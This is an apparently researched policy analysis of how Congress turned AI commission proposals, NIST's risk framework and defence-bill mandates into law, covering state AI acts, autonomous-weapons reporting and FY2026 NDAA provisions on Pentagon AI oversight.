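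Congress was much less willing to adopt the commission's expensive ideas. In March 2020 the commission wanted the government to double non-defence spending on AI research immediately, to $2 billion for fiscal 2021. The president had requested $973 million for the year before. The commission argued that universities were falling behind. Over five years, federal funding for computer science had risen by 12.7 per cent, while tenure-track posts in the field had risen by 118 per cent. More researchers were competing for each grant, and many were leaving for industry.

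The final report went much further and called for $32 billion a year by fiscal 2026. Congress has appropriated nothing close to that.

Part of the difficulty was procedural. The March memo explained that the Pentagon could pay for most of the defence proposals by moving money within its existing total. The civilian proposals needed larger budgets for agencies such as the National Science Foundation, which only the appropriations committees could provide. The commission's best allies, including Langevin and Stefanik, sat instead in the part of Congress that writes the NDAA, which could not fund the commission's biggest request.

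The commission also proposed a United States Digital Service Academy to train technical specialists, who would then have to work as civil servants for a period. Its proposed National Reserve Digital Corps would have let technologists with other jobs work for the government 38 days a year. The commissioners called these "two bold workforce moves" because they thought existing scholarship schemes were too small to fill the shortage. Neither is known to have become law.

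Congress accepted several cheaper proposals about staff. The FY2021 act covered AI training for human resources officers and testing recruits for computational thinking, the ability to break a problem into steps that a computer could follow. It also directed the Pentagon to use an existing exchange programme to bring in people from technology companies. These measures may help an agency recognise and use talent, but they do not increase the supply.

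### Why so much got through

Commissions do not usually get most of their recommendations adopted. A Congressional Research Service report (2026) records the criticism that decision-makers mostly ignore them. The political scientist Jordan Tama studied 51 national security commissions and found that those not prompted by a crisis had about 31 per cent of their recommendations fully adopted. The figure was about half for those the executive branch created after a crisis.

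*Recipe for Success* (2025), a study of the Cyberspace Solarium Commission by the Foundation for Defense of Democracies (FDD), cites Tama's figures. The cyber commission is a useful comparison because Congress created it in the same act as the AI commission, neither was prompted by a particular crisis, and 22 of its provisions entered the same FY2021 NDAA. Within two years the government had carried out, at least in part, 58 per cent of its 82 original recommendations. FDD houses the project that continues the cyber commission's work, so it is judging the success of work it is involved in. But that project publishes a yearly assessment of every recommendation, and the AI commission left nothing similar.

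Both commissions drafted legislation. The cyber commission turned 54 of its recommendations into more than 250 pages of legislative text, and the AI commission attached an appendix of legislative text to its first set of proposals. A legislator who likes an idea normally has to find someone to draft it, settle which existing law it amends and decide which official is responsible. With a finished draft, most of that work is done. Drafting also forces a commission to be specific. Its members might all support a recommendation to "improve coordination" in a report, but to write it into a bill they have to name the people who will coordinate.

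Both commissions also had allies on the relevant committee. Four sitting members of Congress, including Langevin, served on the cyber commission. The AI commission had no sitting legislators, but Langevin chaired the House subcommittee that handled military technology, and Stefanik was its senior Republican. Both had helped create the AI commission, so they had a stake in its success. MeriTalk's *Reps. Langevin, Stefanik Incorporating AI Recommendations, Growing Workforce in FY 2022 NDAA* reports that, within weeks of receiving the commission's final proposals, they promised to include them in the next bill.

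Timing was probably as important. The AI commission published proposals each quarter rather than spending two years on one large report. It released the first set just after the president's budget request, when Congress was starting on the year's defence bill. In September, with both chambers' versions pending, the commissioners testified, matching their proposals to numbered sections of each bill and explaining which version they preferred. As a result, the act containing the most of the commission's proposals became law two months before its final report came out. The National Academies' study of AI and jobs, by contrast, came out nearly two years late, with no particular bill pending to take up its advice.

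Luck also helped. The pandemic kept lobbyists away from Congress in 2020, and Mark Montgomery, the cyber commission's executive director, recalled that the commission's ready-made drafts became some of the easiest material for legislators to find. The AI commission was then offering drafts for the same bill, so it may have benefited too.

There were only two commissions and both succeeded, so nobody can tell which of these advantages mattered most. The subject may explain much of their success, because in 2020 neither party had a fixed position on AI in the armed forces, and most of the enacted proposals were for the government to use more of it. A commission that drafted equally good bills to restrict AI developers would have met organised opposition.

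The yearly defence bill has also become a less dependable route into law. The House passed its FY2027 version by only 216 votes to 212, a week after Senate Democrats blocked their own chamber's version, mainly over the war in Iran (Lee, 2026, *House Passes $1.15 Trillion Defense Spending Bill*). House leaders also planned to attach a disputed bill on voter identification. A commission that timed its work to this year's act would have made its modest AI proposals depend on a bill contested over a war and an election law.

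### The commissioners' commercial interests

Four of the 15 commissioners were executives of Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle, which compete to sell cloud computing to the government. At the time, the Pentagon was planning a single cloud contract worth $10 billion. Schmidt left the board of Google's parent company in 2019 but remained a technical adviser until 2020, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *As National AI Panel Shuts Down, New Think Tank Emerges to Continue Its Work*. He was also a leading investor in Rebellion Defense, an AI company that sold to the Pentagon.

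Some of the commission's proposals would have brought business to such companies. It proposed a Pentagon platform for AI projects that would draw on computing from a pool of approved cloud providers, and a department-wide effort to automate office work with commercial AI. Meredith Whittaker, then faculty director of the AI Now Institute at New York University, told Simonite that the commission was an "extraordinarily conflicted quasi-government body" whose work could bring large technology companies hundreds of millions of dollars.

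Ylli Bajraktari, the commission's executive director, replied that most commissioners came from outside the technology industry, that legislators and agencies had appointed them, and that the commission had consulted hundreds of companies and academics as well as foreign allies. Schmidt's spokesperson said Schmidt had filed the required ethics forms and Pentagon lawyers had reviewed them. A practical defence is that much of the expertise in advanced AI in 2018 was inside a few companies, and a panel without it might have given worse advice.

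These replies answer only part of the objection. Executives were a minority of the members, but the chair was among those with investments at stake. A legal review can confirm that members disclosed their interests, but it doesn't remove those interests. EPIC's lawsuit forced the release of the ethics forms, but the details were blacked out, so the public can't check which proposals related to which holdings.

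The content of the enacted proposals gives the objection mixed support. A new test for army recruits, for example, has no obvious benefit for a cloud company. The commission's omissions are stronger evidence of bias. Ben Winters, a lawyer at EPIC, supported some of its safeguards, including formal assessments of the privacy risks of AI systems that affect Americans. But he complained that it leaned towards deploying AI and had not proposed a general privacy law or any firm rights for people whom AI harms. A privacy law would have constrained several commissioners' employers. Still, much of the tilt came from the statute, in which Congress told the commission to advance AI for national security, so a panel of retired generals might well have left out the same things.

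Four days after the commission closed, Schmidt announced a private successor, the Special Competitive Studies Project. Bajraktari became its chief executive, and other staff followed him. Its board of advisers included Work and Mac Thornberry, the former House Armed Services chair after whom Congress named the FY2021 NDAA. Such a body can keep pressing for a commission's proposals after the commission ends, as FDD recommends, but Schmidt, whose family foundation paid for this one, was an investor in the AI industry.

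### The National AI Research Resource

One proposal that Congress adopted in 2021 is still unfinished. The commission worried that companies had the computers and data needed for leading AI research, while universities mostly did not. It proposed a National AI Research Resource, a shared national service that would give researchers computing power, data sets and software. In March 2020 it recommended a task force to plan the resource and a pilot to test it.

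Congress created the task force in the National AI Initiative Act. According to the text on CustomsMobile, the statute gave it 12 members, four each from federal agencies, universities and private organisations. They had to judge whether the resource was feasible and propose a detailed plan for it, including who would own and run it, how to protect privacy and civil rights, and how to pay for it. According to PolicyRisk, their interim report was due 12 months after the last appointment and the final report six months after that, and the task force ended 90 days later. Because the deadlines ran from the last appointment, the members had their full time to work, but a delay in choosing them would have postponed every deadline.

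The final report required by the statute came out in January 2023 and estimated the plan's cost at about $2.6 billion over six years. Congress did not act on it that year, but President Biden's October 2023 order on AI directed the National Science Foundation to start a pilot, which opened in January 2024.

President Trump rescinded Biden's order a year later, but the pilot was still running, without permanent status, when senators introduced a new bill on the subject in April 2026, according to MeriTalk's *Bipartisan Senators Renew Their Push to Codify NAIRR*. An agency can continue a programme after the order behind it is rescinded, as long as it has the money and nobody tells it to stop, but that is a weak basis for a service that researchers need to plan around for years.

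The CREATE AI Act would make the National AI Research Resource permanent by writing it into the National AI Initiative Act. Supporters hoped to attach an earlier version to the FY2025 NDAA, but Axios' *What's inside the FY25 NDAA for tech* (2024) listed it among the bills left out. Representatives Jay Obernolte (R) and Don Beyer (D) introduced the current House bill in March 2025. The House Science Committee approved an amended version 29–0 on 25 June 2026, according to LegiScan's *CREATE AI Act of 2025* (2025). The Senate bill, which has two Republican and two Democratic sponsors, went to the Commerce Committee. It would also support work on making AI safer and more reliable, according to *Young, Colleagues Introduce Bill to Advance AI Innovation, Reliability for Americans* (Office of Sen. Todd Young, 2026).

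Nearly six years after Congress ordered the plan, the resource has a working pilot and a committee has voted unanimously for legislation to support it, but no law makes it permanent. Neither full chamber appears to have voted on the legislation, which will lapse if it does not pass before this Congress ends in early January 2027.

Obernolte also worked with the Democrat Lori Trahan on *The Great American AI Act Discussion Draft* (Office of Rep. Trahan, 2026), a much larger package that includes a section on the research resource. The package would also override state AI laws for three years (Kelley, 2026, *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years*). A large bill may give the resource a better chance of reaching a vote, but this one would tie it to one of the most disputed questions in AI policy.

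The resource has support from both parties. It also had finished designs and sponsors in the right committees, the same advantages that helped get the steering committee into law. The most obvious difference is that the resource needs hundreds of millions of dollars a year, while the steering committee needed a few hours of senior officials' time.

### A permanent committee with no bill to write

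The National AI Initiative Act also created the National AI Advisory Committee, the standing body of outside experts whose subjects include artificial general intelligence. The Secretary of Commerce appoints its members. Most federal advisory committees expire after two years unless renewed, but PolicyRisk notes that Congress exempted this one. On paper, it is therefore much more durable than the AI commission, which had to finish its work and close.

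In May 2023 the committee's first annual report urged the government to strengthen AI leadership in every agency, promote NIST's voluntary risk framework and carry out the research resource plan. Biden's order that October led agencies to appoint chief AI officers and started the resource pilot. The committee may have contributed to these steps, but the task force had already argued for the resource in detail, and by then the White House was getting advice on AI from many sources. No statute is known to be based on the committee's recommendations.

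The committee's position makes that less surprising. Its main job is to advise the president and the White House's AI office, so its influence depends on whether the current administration wants its advice. It had no equivalent of Langevin and Stefanik, who had founded the AI commission and could put its drafts into a bill themselves. It also had no final deadline, so there was no obvious moment when Congress had to respond.

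A committee that is permanent in law may not stay active either. GAO listed the committee among ten AI oversight and advisory groups in September 2025, but it was describing the roles those groups "are to have", so the listing does not show whether the committee was still meeting.

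## Guidance and reports that later laws built on

Congress ordered the voluntary risk framework in the same act that created the National AI Advisory Committee, which urged the government to promote it. Later laws have built on the framework more than on the committee's advice. A state legislator who wants companies to manage the risks of AI can cite the framework by title in one line instead of writing a technical standard.

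### How NIST wrote the framework

The National AI Initiative Act gave NIST two years to work with companies, other agencies and outside groups on a voluntary framework for managing the risks of AI. The framework was to include common definitions of properties such as safety, privacy and fairness, and methods for assessing them. The act also required NIST to update the framework periodically.

The first edition was due on 1 January 2023. NIST released it on 26 January, 25 days late, a much shorter delay than for the study of AI and jobs that the same act ordered.

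NIST started early, asking for public comments in July 2021. It issued a concept paper that December and full drafts in March and August 2022. It held three workshops, and more than 240 organisations sent about 400 sets of comments on the drafts. The framework was also much closer to the agency's usual work than the Commerce report on eight technologies was, since NIST had published a widely used cybersecurity framework in 2014.

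The AI framework divides the work into four functions: govern, map, measure and manage. A company that uses AI to rank job applicants would decide who is responsible for the system and what rules they must follow (govern). It would write down what the system is for, whom it affects and what could go wrong (map). It would then test the system, for example by comparing its error rates for men and women (measure), and use the results to decide whether to fix it, restrict it or stop using it (manage).

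NIST lists 72 more specific outcomes under these headings but sets no pass mark. Each organisation decides how much risk to accept, and NIST does not certify the result. This flexibility suits a voluntary document but causes problems when a law makes a company's liability depend on whether it followed the framework.

### Colorado's act, repealed before it took effect

The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 24-205*, passed in May 2024, required developers of "high-risk" AI systems, and the businesses using them (deployers), to take reasonable care to protect people from algorithmic discrimination. High-risk systems are those that make, or are a substantial factor in making, decisions about matters such as jobs, loans, housing and health care.

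Most deployers had to run a risk-management programme that was "reasonable considering" the latest version of NIST's framework, the international standard ISO/IEC 42001, or another recognised framework at least as strict as the act. The attorney general could also designate a framework. Whether a programme was reasonable also depended on the size of the business, the nature of its systems and the sensitivity of its data.

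If the attorney general sued a deployer that had met all its duties under this section and any rules the attorney general added, the court would presume that the deployer had used reasonable care unless the state showed otherwise.

Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026), a law firm's note, describes a programme consistent with the NIST framework as a way to demonstrate reasonable care. But the act presumed reasonable care only if a deployer also met the same section's requirements for impact assessments at least once a year, yearly checks for discrimination, notices to consumers and a chance to appeal. Developers could earn a similar presumption, but the section on their duties did not mention the framework.

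The framework mattered more in a separate defence for companies that had already broken the law. A company could escape liability if it had found and corrected the violation itself, through user feedback, adversarial testing or internal review, and otherwise complied with a recognised framework such as NIST's. IRMI, which publishes reference material on insurance and risk, notes that the company had to prove this to the attorney general. Proving compliance with NIST's framework could have been hard because it sets no threshold for compliance, but no company ever had to do so.

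Colorado postponed the act from February to June 2026 and then repealed it. Governor Jared Polis set up a working group in October 2025, and the legislature adopted the group's March 2026 proposal almost word for word, according to Shook, Hardy & Bacon's *Colorado Hits Reset on AI Regulation*. The replacement passed the House 57–6 and the Senate 34–1, the legal news site LawFuel reported, and Polis signed it on 14 May 2026.

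The new law, the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026), focuses on telling people when software affects decisions about them. A business must give notice before it uses such a system and explain an unfavourable decision within 30 days. It must also offer a human review to the extent commercially reasonable. The law drops the duty to run a risk-management programme and the defence for companies that followed a framework. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) gives a start date of 1 January 2027, unless a lawsuit by the AI developer xAI delays it.

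*Colorado Repeals and Replaces Its AI Act* (Levi and Ghaemmaghami, 2026) attributes the change to complaints from industry and the federal government. According to a post on the law-blog network LexBlog, Colorado removed the parts of the old act that a presidential order had criticised most directly, including the risk-management programme. So the federal executive helped to defeat a state rule that relied on federal guidance. The courts probably had less influence on the new law's content. A federal judge blocked enforcement of the old act on 27 April 2026 (Scace, 2026, *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law*), about six weeks after the working group released its proposal.

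Colorado's act, too, had its origins outside NIST's framework. The Future of Privacy Forum, a think tank, found that the bill closely followed one in Connecticut, and the LexBlog post suggests that the Colorado act's overall structure came from the European Union's AI Act. NIST's framework supplied a benchmark for one of the duties. Without it, the drafters could have cited the ISO standard alone and kept nearly everything else.

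### Texas's narrower use of NIST's guidance

The Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act became law in June 2025 and took effect on 1 January 2026. It bans developing or deploying AI with certain intentions, such as discriminating unlawfully or encouraging people to harm themselves. Only the state attorney general can enforce it.

Texas does not require anyone to follow NIST's guidance, but under one of the act's defences, a company is not liable if it discovers a violation through internal review while substantially complying with NIST's guidance on generative AI or another recognised framework. A company that learns of the violation from the attorney general cannot use this defence, even if it followed the guidance. A separate defence covers companies that find a violation through testing or a complaint, whether or not they followed NIST's guidance.

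In July 2024, NIST published the document that Texas names, a companion to the main framework. It lists 12 risks of generative AI and suggests ways to handle them. President Biden's October 2023 order called for the companion, which Congress had not specifically requested, and NIST met the order's 270-day deadline. The guidance stayed in place after President Trump rescinded the order, and Texas wrote it into law five months later, though NIST could still revise or withdraw it.

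The Texas legislature had no regular session in 2026 to change the act. A federal law overriding state AI rules is a greater threat to the act. Congress dropped such a provision shortly before passing the FY2026 NDAA, and Basumallik and colleagues expect the FY2027 bill could include a similar one.

### No equivalent rule in federal law

Congress called NIST's framework voluntary when it ordered it, and no known federal statute requires private companies to follow it. The Federal Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Act, which senators introduced in November 2023, would have required federal agencies to use the framework, but the bill expired with that Congress in January 2025. OMB's 2024 memorandum encouraged agencies, but did not require them, to draw on the framework for practices beyond OMB's own minimum safeguards.

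Procurement rules could give NIST's work more force, because a company that wants a government contract has to accept the terms. In the FY2026 NDAA, Congress told the Pentagon to write security requirements for AI contractors. Basumallik and colleagues report that these must draw on existing documents, including NIST's SP 800 series, its older guidance on computer security. This series is separate from NIST's AI risk framework, but the law shows how Congress can turn voluntary guidance into a contract requirement.

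The main pressure to revise the framework has come from the White House. Its AI Action Plan of July 2025 recommended that NIST remove references to misinformation, to diversity, equity and inclusion, and to climate change. The plan set no deadline. NIST had already expected to formally review the framework, with outside comments, by 2028.

A NIST revision could change state law without a vote in the state. Colorado's act referred to the "latest version" of the framework, and Texas refers to the most recent version of the generative AI companion. This keeps the laws up to date as guidance ages quickly, but it also lets a future administration alter what the state relies on. The companion lists false information, harmful bias and environmental effects among its 12 risks, so the changes the White House wants would directly affect it if NIST made them. Both states reduced this danger by also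 accepting other recognised frameworks.

### Three years of questions about autonomous weapons

Congress can also build on one of its own earlier demands by making it stricter. It has done this with the briefings, reports and notices it requires about the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09 on autonomous weapons. The Pentagon issued the directive in 2012 on its own authority and revised it in January 2023.

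The directive requires weapons to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. Basumallik and colleagues cite Kelley Sayler of the Congressional Research Service, who explains that a person need not control the weapon by hand but must assess the surroundings and decide to deploy it, after which it can operate autonomously. Three senior officials must approve a weapon at each of the directive's two reviews.

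Congress added a reporting duty in each of three successive defence acts.

| Act | What the Pentagon must provide | What Congress could still miss |
|---|---|---|
| FY2024 | A briefing within 30 days of any change to the directive, with the reasons | How the Pentagon applies the directive to actual weapons |
| FY2025 | A yearly report through 2029 on lethal autonomous weapons approved and deployed, including any with a waiver | A new waiver, until the next yearly report |
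| FY2026 (section 1061) | A written notice within 30 days of a waiver, with the reason and expected duration | An extension of the waiver beyond that duration |

The reporting duties covered first the policy, then the weapons under it, and then the exceptions. Each new duty gave Congress something the previous one did not, but members could have found the gaps by reading the statutes, without reading any of the reports. The Pentagon can have delivered at most one yearly report in the year between the FY2025 and FY2026 acts, so Congress had little reporting experience to draw on when it wrote section 1061.

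Basumallik and colleagues also propose that Congress require the Pentagon to provide an update when it extends a waiver, and regular updates on any waiver without an end date. Otherwise, a waiver from an earlier year might continue without appearing in the yearly reports.

The oldest of the three duties, the FY2024 briefing, may have applied in 2026. On 5 June President Trump ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days, by 3 September, and to review it every year. Any change to the directive would have required the briefing. A news search found no report that the Pentagon issued the update, though it could have briefed the committees in private.

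### The rules proposed for FY2027

The House and Senate FY2027 bills would both go beyond requiring reports, but to different degrees. The House bill would require the Pentagon's updated policy to preserve human command responsibility and include procedures for identifying who authorises, supervises and ends each use of force. The Pentagon would still write the policy, so the House provision is partly another mandate.

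The Senate committee's version would write many of the rules into the statute. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026), human operators would have to be able to supervise a weapon, intervene and shut it down. The system would need a fail-safe that allows manual control and would have to record the data and logic behind its choice of targets. The bill would also require the directive's review process by law, set criteria for testing, and create a repository of failures and near misses. It would forbid the use of AI in any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon, but it does not include Senator Kirsten Gillibrand's proposal to forbid AI in nuclear targeting.

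Along with these limits, the committee endorses lethal autonomous weapons and urges the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of them and of military AI. It also assigns the Pentagon's operational testing office to check that the weapons work in realistic conditions, though the administration had proposed cutting that office's budget by two-thirds. If the office has too few testers, this could become another requirement that the Pentagon meets mainly on paper.

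Field (2026) found in *Reading through the Lines of the FY2027 NDAA* that the Senate bill contains many new reporting requirements, so it would not replace reports with rules either.

Congress had not passed a final version by mid-November. *Senators still see NDAA as chance for online safety legislation* (Mollenkamp, 2026) reported that one was expected in the lame-duck session, between the November election and the start of the new Congress in January. Negotiators could keep the Senate's rules, take the House's looser instructions, or drop both.

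### Whether the reports led to the rules

The Senate bill clearly builds on the directive, since it repeats the directive's phrase about appropriate human judgement and adopts its review process. It is much less clear whether the bill also builds on the reports, which are not easily available to the public. No provision is known to come from one of them. Congress had similarly written use-case inventories into law after an executive order started the practice.

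A rule that dealt with a problem first disclosed in a report would be stronger evidence of a link. The treatment of waivers counts against a link. In December 2025 Congress required prompt notice of waivers, but the detailed rules that the Senate committee produced six months later do not directly address the waiver process, as Basumallik and colleagues note. It is unclear whether the Pentagon could still grant waivers under those rules. If a notice had alarmed the committee, the bill would probably have settled that question. But the Pentagon may have granted no waivers in that time, in which case section 1061 had produced no notices.

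Members of both parties proposed the ban on AI nuclear launch decisions in 2023, before the first of the three reporting duties became law that December. Most of the other provisions came together quickly in June 2026. Senators Chris Coons and Jack Reed introduced a bill on 8 June, three days after the president's order, and the committee finished its draft two days later, largely following their text. The draft also took substantial parts of a bill by Senator Mark Kelly and Representative Suhas Subramanyam. O'Shaughnessy and Oyer (2026) describe Kelly's provision in *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’* as a way to keep humans in authority over lethal force as the military uses more AI.

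This timing fits a response to the Pentagon's public dispute with Anthropic, which began in February 2026, better than a gradual response to reports. The route into the bill also resembled that of the AI commission's successful proposals. Reed, the senior Democrat on the committee, already had a finished text while the committee was writing the defence bill.

The reporting duties could still have helped less visibly. Staff who had followed the directive through three defence acts would have known how its reviews worked and where its wording was vague, making it easier to draft rules quickly. Interviews with those staff would be the best test of this. The committee's written explanation of the bill would also be good evidence if it cited something the Pentagon had reported to justify a provision. The Pentagon could settle a narrower question by releasing any waiver notices it sent between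 December 2025 and June 2026, or confirming there were none.

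## What Congress has ordered the Pentagon to report on advanced AI

Congress ordered the Pentagon to plan for AI about five years before it began asking for briefings on autonomous weapons. Section 238 of the FY2019 NDAA required the Secretary of Defense to coordinate the department's many AI projects and assign a senior official to lead the work and write a strategic plan. It also gave the secretary a year to define AI for the department.

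The Pentagon published a summary of an AI strategy in February 2019, six months after the act became law. In a 2022 audit, GAO found that the strategy and its associated plans lacked some elements of a complete strategy, such as a full account of the resources required. The department had also started an inventory of its AI projects without an overall plan for finishing it. Congress therefore learned the Pentagon's goals for AI but not their full cost or how much AI the department already had.

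Section 238(g) supplied a definition of AI for immediate use, a list of five overlapping descriptions. They include systems that learn from data and systems that do tasks requiring human-like perception, planning or communication. Congress used the definition again in December 2025, when it ordered the Pentagon to study AI that might match people across most intellectual tasks.

### A committee on AI that does not exist yet

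The December 2025 order is section 1535 of the FY2026 NDAA, which creates the Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee. Senator Mike Rounds had proposed an "Artificial General Intelligence Steering Committee" that July in *S. 2604* (Rounds, 2025), with the same deadline of 1 April 2026 for setting it up. The deadline was eight months away when Rounds introduced his bill, but only fifteen weeks away when the NDAA became law. DefenseScoop still used the term "artificial general intelligence" in its headline, *NDAA would mandate new DOD steering committee on artificial general intelligence* (2025).

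AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1535 ("Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee")* (2025) reproduces the final text, which names 13 senior officials as members of the committee. The Deputy Secretary of Defense and the Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs, the country's second-ranking military officer, co-chair it. The others are the second-ranking officers of the five armed services and the National Guard Bureau, four under secretaries (for acquisition, research, intelligence and the budget), and the Chief Digital and AI Officer. The secretary may add people from elsewhere in the department, but the Director of National Intelligence has no seat. In 2020, the AI commission objected to the same omission from an earlier steering committee.

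The committee has six tasks:

- write a policy for evaluating, adopting and governing AI systems "more advanced than any existing" ones, and for reducing their risks;
- forecast the technologies that could lead to artificial general intelligence, including AI agents, new chip designs and the infrastructure to run them;
- assess where adversaries are taking AI, including any attempt to build artificial general intelligence;
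- analyse how adding advanced AI to the Pentagon's networks would affect military commanders;
- write a strategy for adopting and overseeing advanced AI, with safeguards, resource requirements and measurable goals;
- work out how to defend against an adversary's advanced AI.

The first task calls for a policy on systems more advanced than any that now exist, but such systems could already be on sale by the time the committee finishes it. The strategy avoids this problem because it covers "advanced or general purpose" AI, a phrase broad enough to include current models. It must also consider how people could override an AI system, and its sections on resources and goals would fill the kind of gap GAO found in the earlier strategy. The text does not define artificial general intelligence.

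The deputy secretary must send the committee's findings to the congressional defence committees by 31 January 2027. The report must be unclassified, with a classified annex if necessary, and the deputy secretary must publish the unclassified part. The publication requirement is valuable because people outside government will be able to look for this report, whereas they cannot tell whether the intelligence director ever wrote the one on foreign deepfakes.

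### The case for the committee, and how it could fail

Basumallik and colleagues, writing for the Institute for Law and AI, a think tank, argue that the committee could make the Pentagon do planning it would otherwise neglect. They note that the department has used similar committees to speed up work on software modernisation and autonomous systems. The members are also senior enough to act on their decisions. Under section 1535, the secretary "shall" establish the committee, whereas the earlier steering committee on emerging technology was optional.

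The same analysis warns that the committee could become a "box-checking exercise". Its members must meet at least once every three months and produce one report. If they started on time, they could comply by meeting three or four times before the report was due. Congress gave them no staff or budget of their own, so any help has to come from people who already have other work.

Busy members may send subordinates instead. Subordinates could write a report that covers all six tasks, but would struggle to settle a dispute between, say, the Army and the research office over who pays for computing. Basumallik and colleagues expect such a group to put off the hard disagreements. The committee continues for 11 months after its report, until 31 December 2027, but Congress has not asked it for anything further.

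The AI commission, whose subject was similarly broad, had its own budget and staff. Its members had time to draft bills but no power to run the department. The steering committee's members have that power but very little time, which is an argument for giving them a small staff. The cost would be trivial for the Pentagon, whose budget plan for the same fiscal year included $13.4 billion for autonomous systems (Axios, 2026).

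### A framework for models already in use

Section 1533 covers AI that the Pentagon uses now or may soon buy. It requires a cross-department team led by the Chief Digital and AI Officer. According to Basumallik and colleagues, the team must write a standard framework for assessing the models in use, covering performance, testing, the documents that developers must supply, security, and compliance with the department's ethical principles. The team must also write guidelines for judging future models and create a process for approving new uses.

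The depth of each assessment is supposed to depend on "ultimate use case-based risk". This is sensible because one model can do very different jobs. A chatbot answering questions about travel expenses might need a light check, but the same model would need a much heavier one if it ranked possible strike targets. Congress left the team to set the thresholds between levels of assessment.

It also set no minimum standard of performance. Basumallik and colleagues have some sympathy for this choice, because a technical threshold in a statute can go out of date and be hard to change. They are more critical of requirements the section does not explain, such as "governance structures". A legislator who thinks the team has done a poor job may struggle to say which part of the law it has failed to carry out.

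The framework is due on 1 June 2027. The department then has until 1 January 2028 to assess its "major" AI systems, those with at least 500 users in the department each year. A system used only for research, development, testing or evaluation does not count until the department deploys it for operations.

The biggest systems easily pass the threshold. Cameron Stanley, then the Chief Digital and AI Officer, told a House subcommittee in May that GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's platform for commercial frontier models, had more than 1.2 million users (Stanley, 2026, *Written Statement for the Record*). He said the Maven Smart System, which combines intelligence from many sources and helps commanders choose targets, had more than 50,000.

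But the number of users doesn't measure how much harm a system could do. A tool for breaking into foreign computer networks might have only 40 trained operators, and this section would not require the department to assess it. Basumallik and colleagues worry that the exclusions cover the frontier of the Pentagon's own AI work, where the stakes may be highest and monitoring hardest. Stanley told the subcommittee that the department intends to build computing centres able to train the largest models on classified data. This plan makes the research exemption more important, because the department would not have to assess a model trained in one of these centres until it had put the model into operation.

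The team needs some cut-off, because GenAI.mil users had already deployed more than 60,000 AI agents by Stanley's count, and fully assessing each one would be impossible. It isn't clear whether an agent with a dozen users counts as a separate system or as part of the platform. Congress could have kept the 500-user rule for ordinary office tools and also covered any system involved in choosing targets or attacking networks, however few users it has. The team could still write such a rule into its own framework.

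This mandate is better than the steering committee's in one respect, because the Pentagon must brief the defence committees within 30 days of reaching each major milestone, beginning with the creation of the team. Members will therefore have several chances to ask about the framework while there is still time to change it.

### Security rules for AI contractors

Section 1513 requires the Pentagon to develop a framework of physical and computer security standards for AI, with advice from industry and universities. The framework must address threats that include insiders, tampering by adversaries and data poisoning, in which someone corrupts the data a model learns from. The department must then change its purchasing rules, or do something equivalent, so that the standards apply to contractors who develop, deploy, store or host AI.

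Congress left the department to decide how strict those standards will be. Officials must weigh the security benefits of each requirement against how much it would slow AI down.

Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth indicated his view of that balance in a January 2026 memo on AI strategy. Basumallik and colleagues quote its statement that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". Alignment means getting an AI system to do what its developers and users intend. The memo was not about section 1513, but the officials who write the standards work for Hegseth. Stanley also emphasized speed in his testimony, reporting that his office could now award some contracts in as little as 45 days.

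The Congressional Research Service lists two other orders in the same act that overlap with this one. Section 1512 requires a policy on the security and governance of all the department's AI. That policy must also cover data poisoning, along with "jailbreaks", prompts that bypass a model's safeguards. Section 6601 directs the head of the National Security Agency to write guidance on protecting AI from theft or sabotage by foreign states. A contractor might eventually have to reconcile all three documents.

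### Which 2026 deadlines the Pentagon met

| Due | Duty | What is publicly known |
|---|---|---|
| 1 April 2026 | Set up the steering committee | No confirmation |
| 1 June 2026 | Set up the model assessment team, then brief Congress within 30 days | No confirmation |
| 16 June 2026 | Report to Congress on the status of the contractor security rules | No confirmation |
| 1 January 2027 | Name leads for specialised areas of model assessment | Not yet due |
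| 31 January 2027 | Steering committee's report, to Congress and the public | Not yet due |
| 1 June 2027 | Model assessment framework | Not yet due |
| 31 December 2027 | Steering committee ends | – |
| 1 January 2028 | Assess all major AI systems | Not yet due |
| 31 December 2030 | Model assessment team ends | – |

No known public document shows whether the Pentagon met any of the three 2026 deadlines. Basumallik and colleagues had found nothing public by 30 June to show whether the steering committee existed or had met. They did not treat this as a sign of failure, because the law doesn't require the Pentagon to announce either step. Later searches have found no sign of the committee. The briefing on the assessment team and the status report on security were for congressional committees, which seldom publish such material.

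Stanley's testimony is slightly more informative. He is a member of the steering committee by law, and he appeared before the subcommittee that oversees military AI six weeks after the deadline for creating the committee. His seven-page statement described the department's AI strategy, seven priority projects and plans for new computing centres, but it did not mention the committee. It also omitted the assessment team he was about to lead, though that team was not due for another two weeks. He would probably have mentioned the committee if it had been busy and important to the department. But the statement was meant to show what his office was supplying to the armed forces, so a new planning group may have seemed irrelevant.

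He did say that some of GenAI.mil's agents were searching the US Code to help the department "meet legislative requirements in record time". If the agents also help staff find reporting mandates, they could shorten a search that used to take months, though finding a mandate faster would not speed up the work it requires.

### Senator Banks's letter

The clearest public sign of interest from Congress came before the deadline, when Senator Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, wrote to Hegseth about the steering committee on 3 March 2026. The letter, in the Office of Senator Jim Banks' *Banks Outlines Priorities for Pentagon’s U.S.—China AI Strategy as Tech Rivalry Intensifies* (2026), is more specific than the statute. Banks wanted to know which companies and scientists mattered most to China's frontier AI, how far they were behind their American rivals, and how well the US government could predict,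 before a Chinese model's release, what it would do.

He also asked whether AI could become so good at AI research that its progress would suddenly accelerate, and whether this could give one country a lasting lead. Other questions concerned sabotage of American AI development and secret Chinese data centres. He suggested looking for signs of the data centres, such as power use, cooling and chip shipments. Banks acknowledged that many of these questions need intelligence from outside the Pentagon, and proposed that the committee tell the intelligence agencies what it needed to know.

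Banks requested a staff-level briefing within 60 days, or by 2 May. No reply from the Pentagon is easy to find, but officials could have briefed his staff without either side announcing it. If they did, the public and most other members of Congress learned nothing from it.

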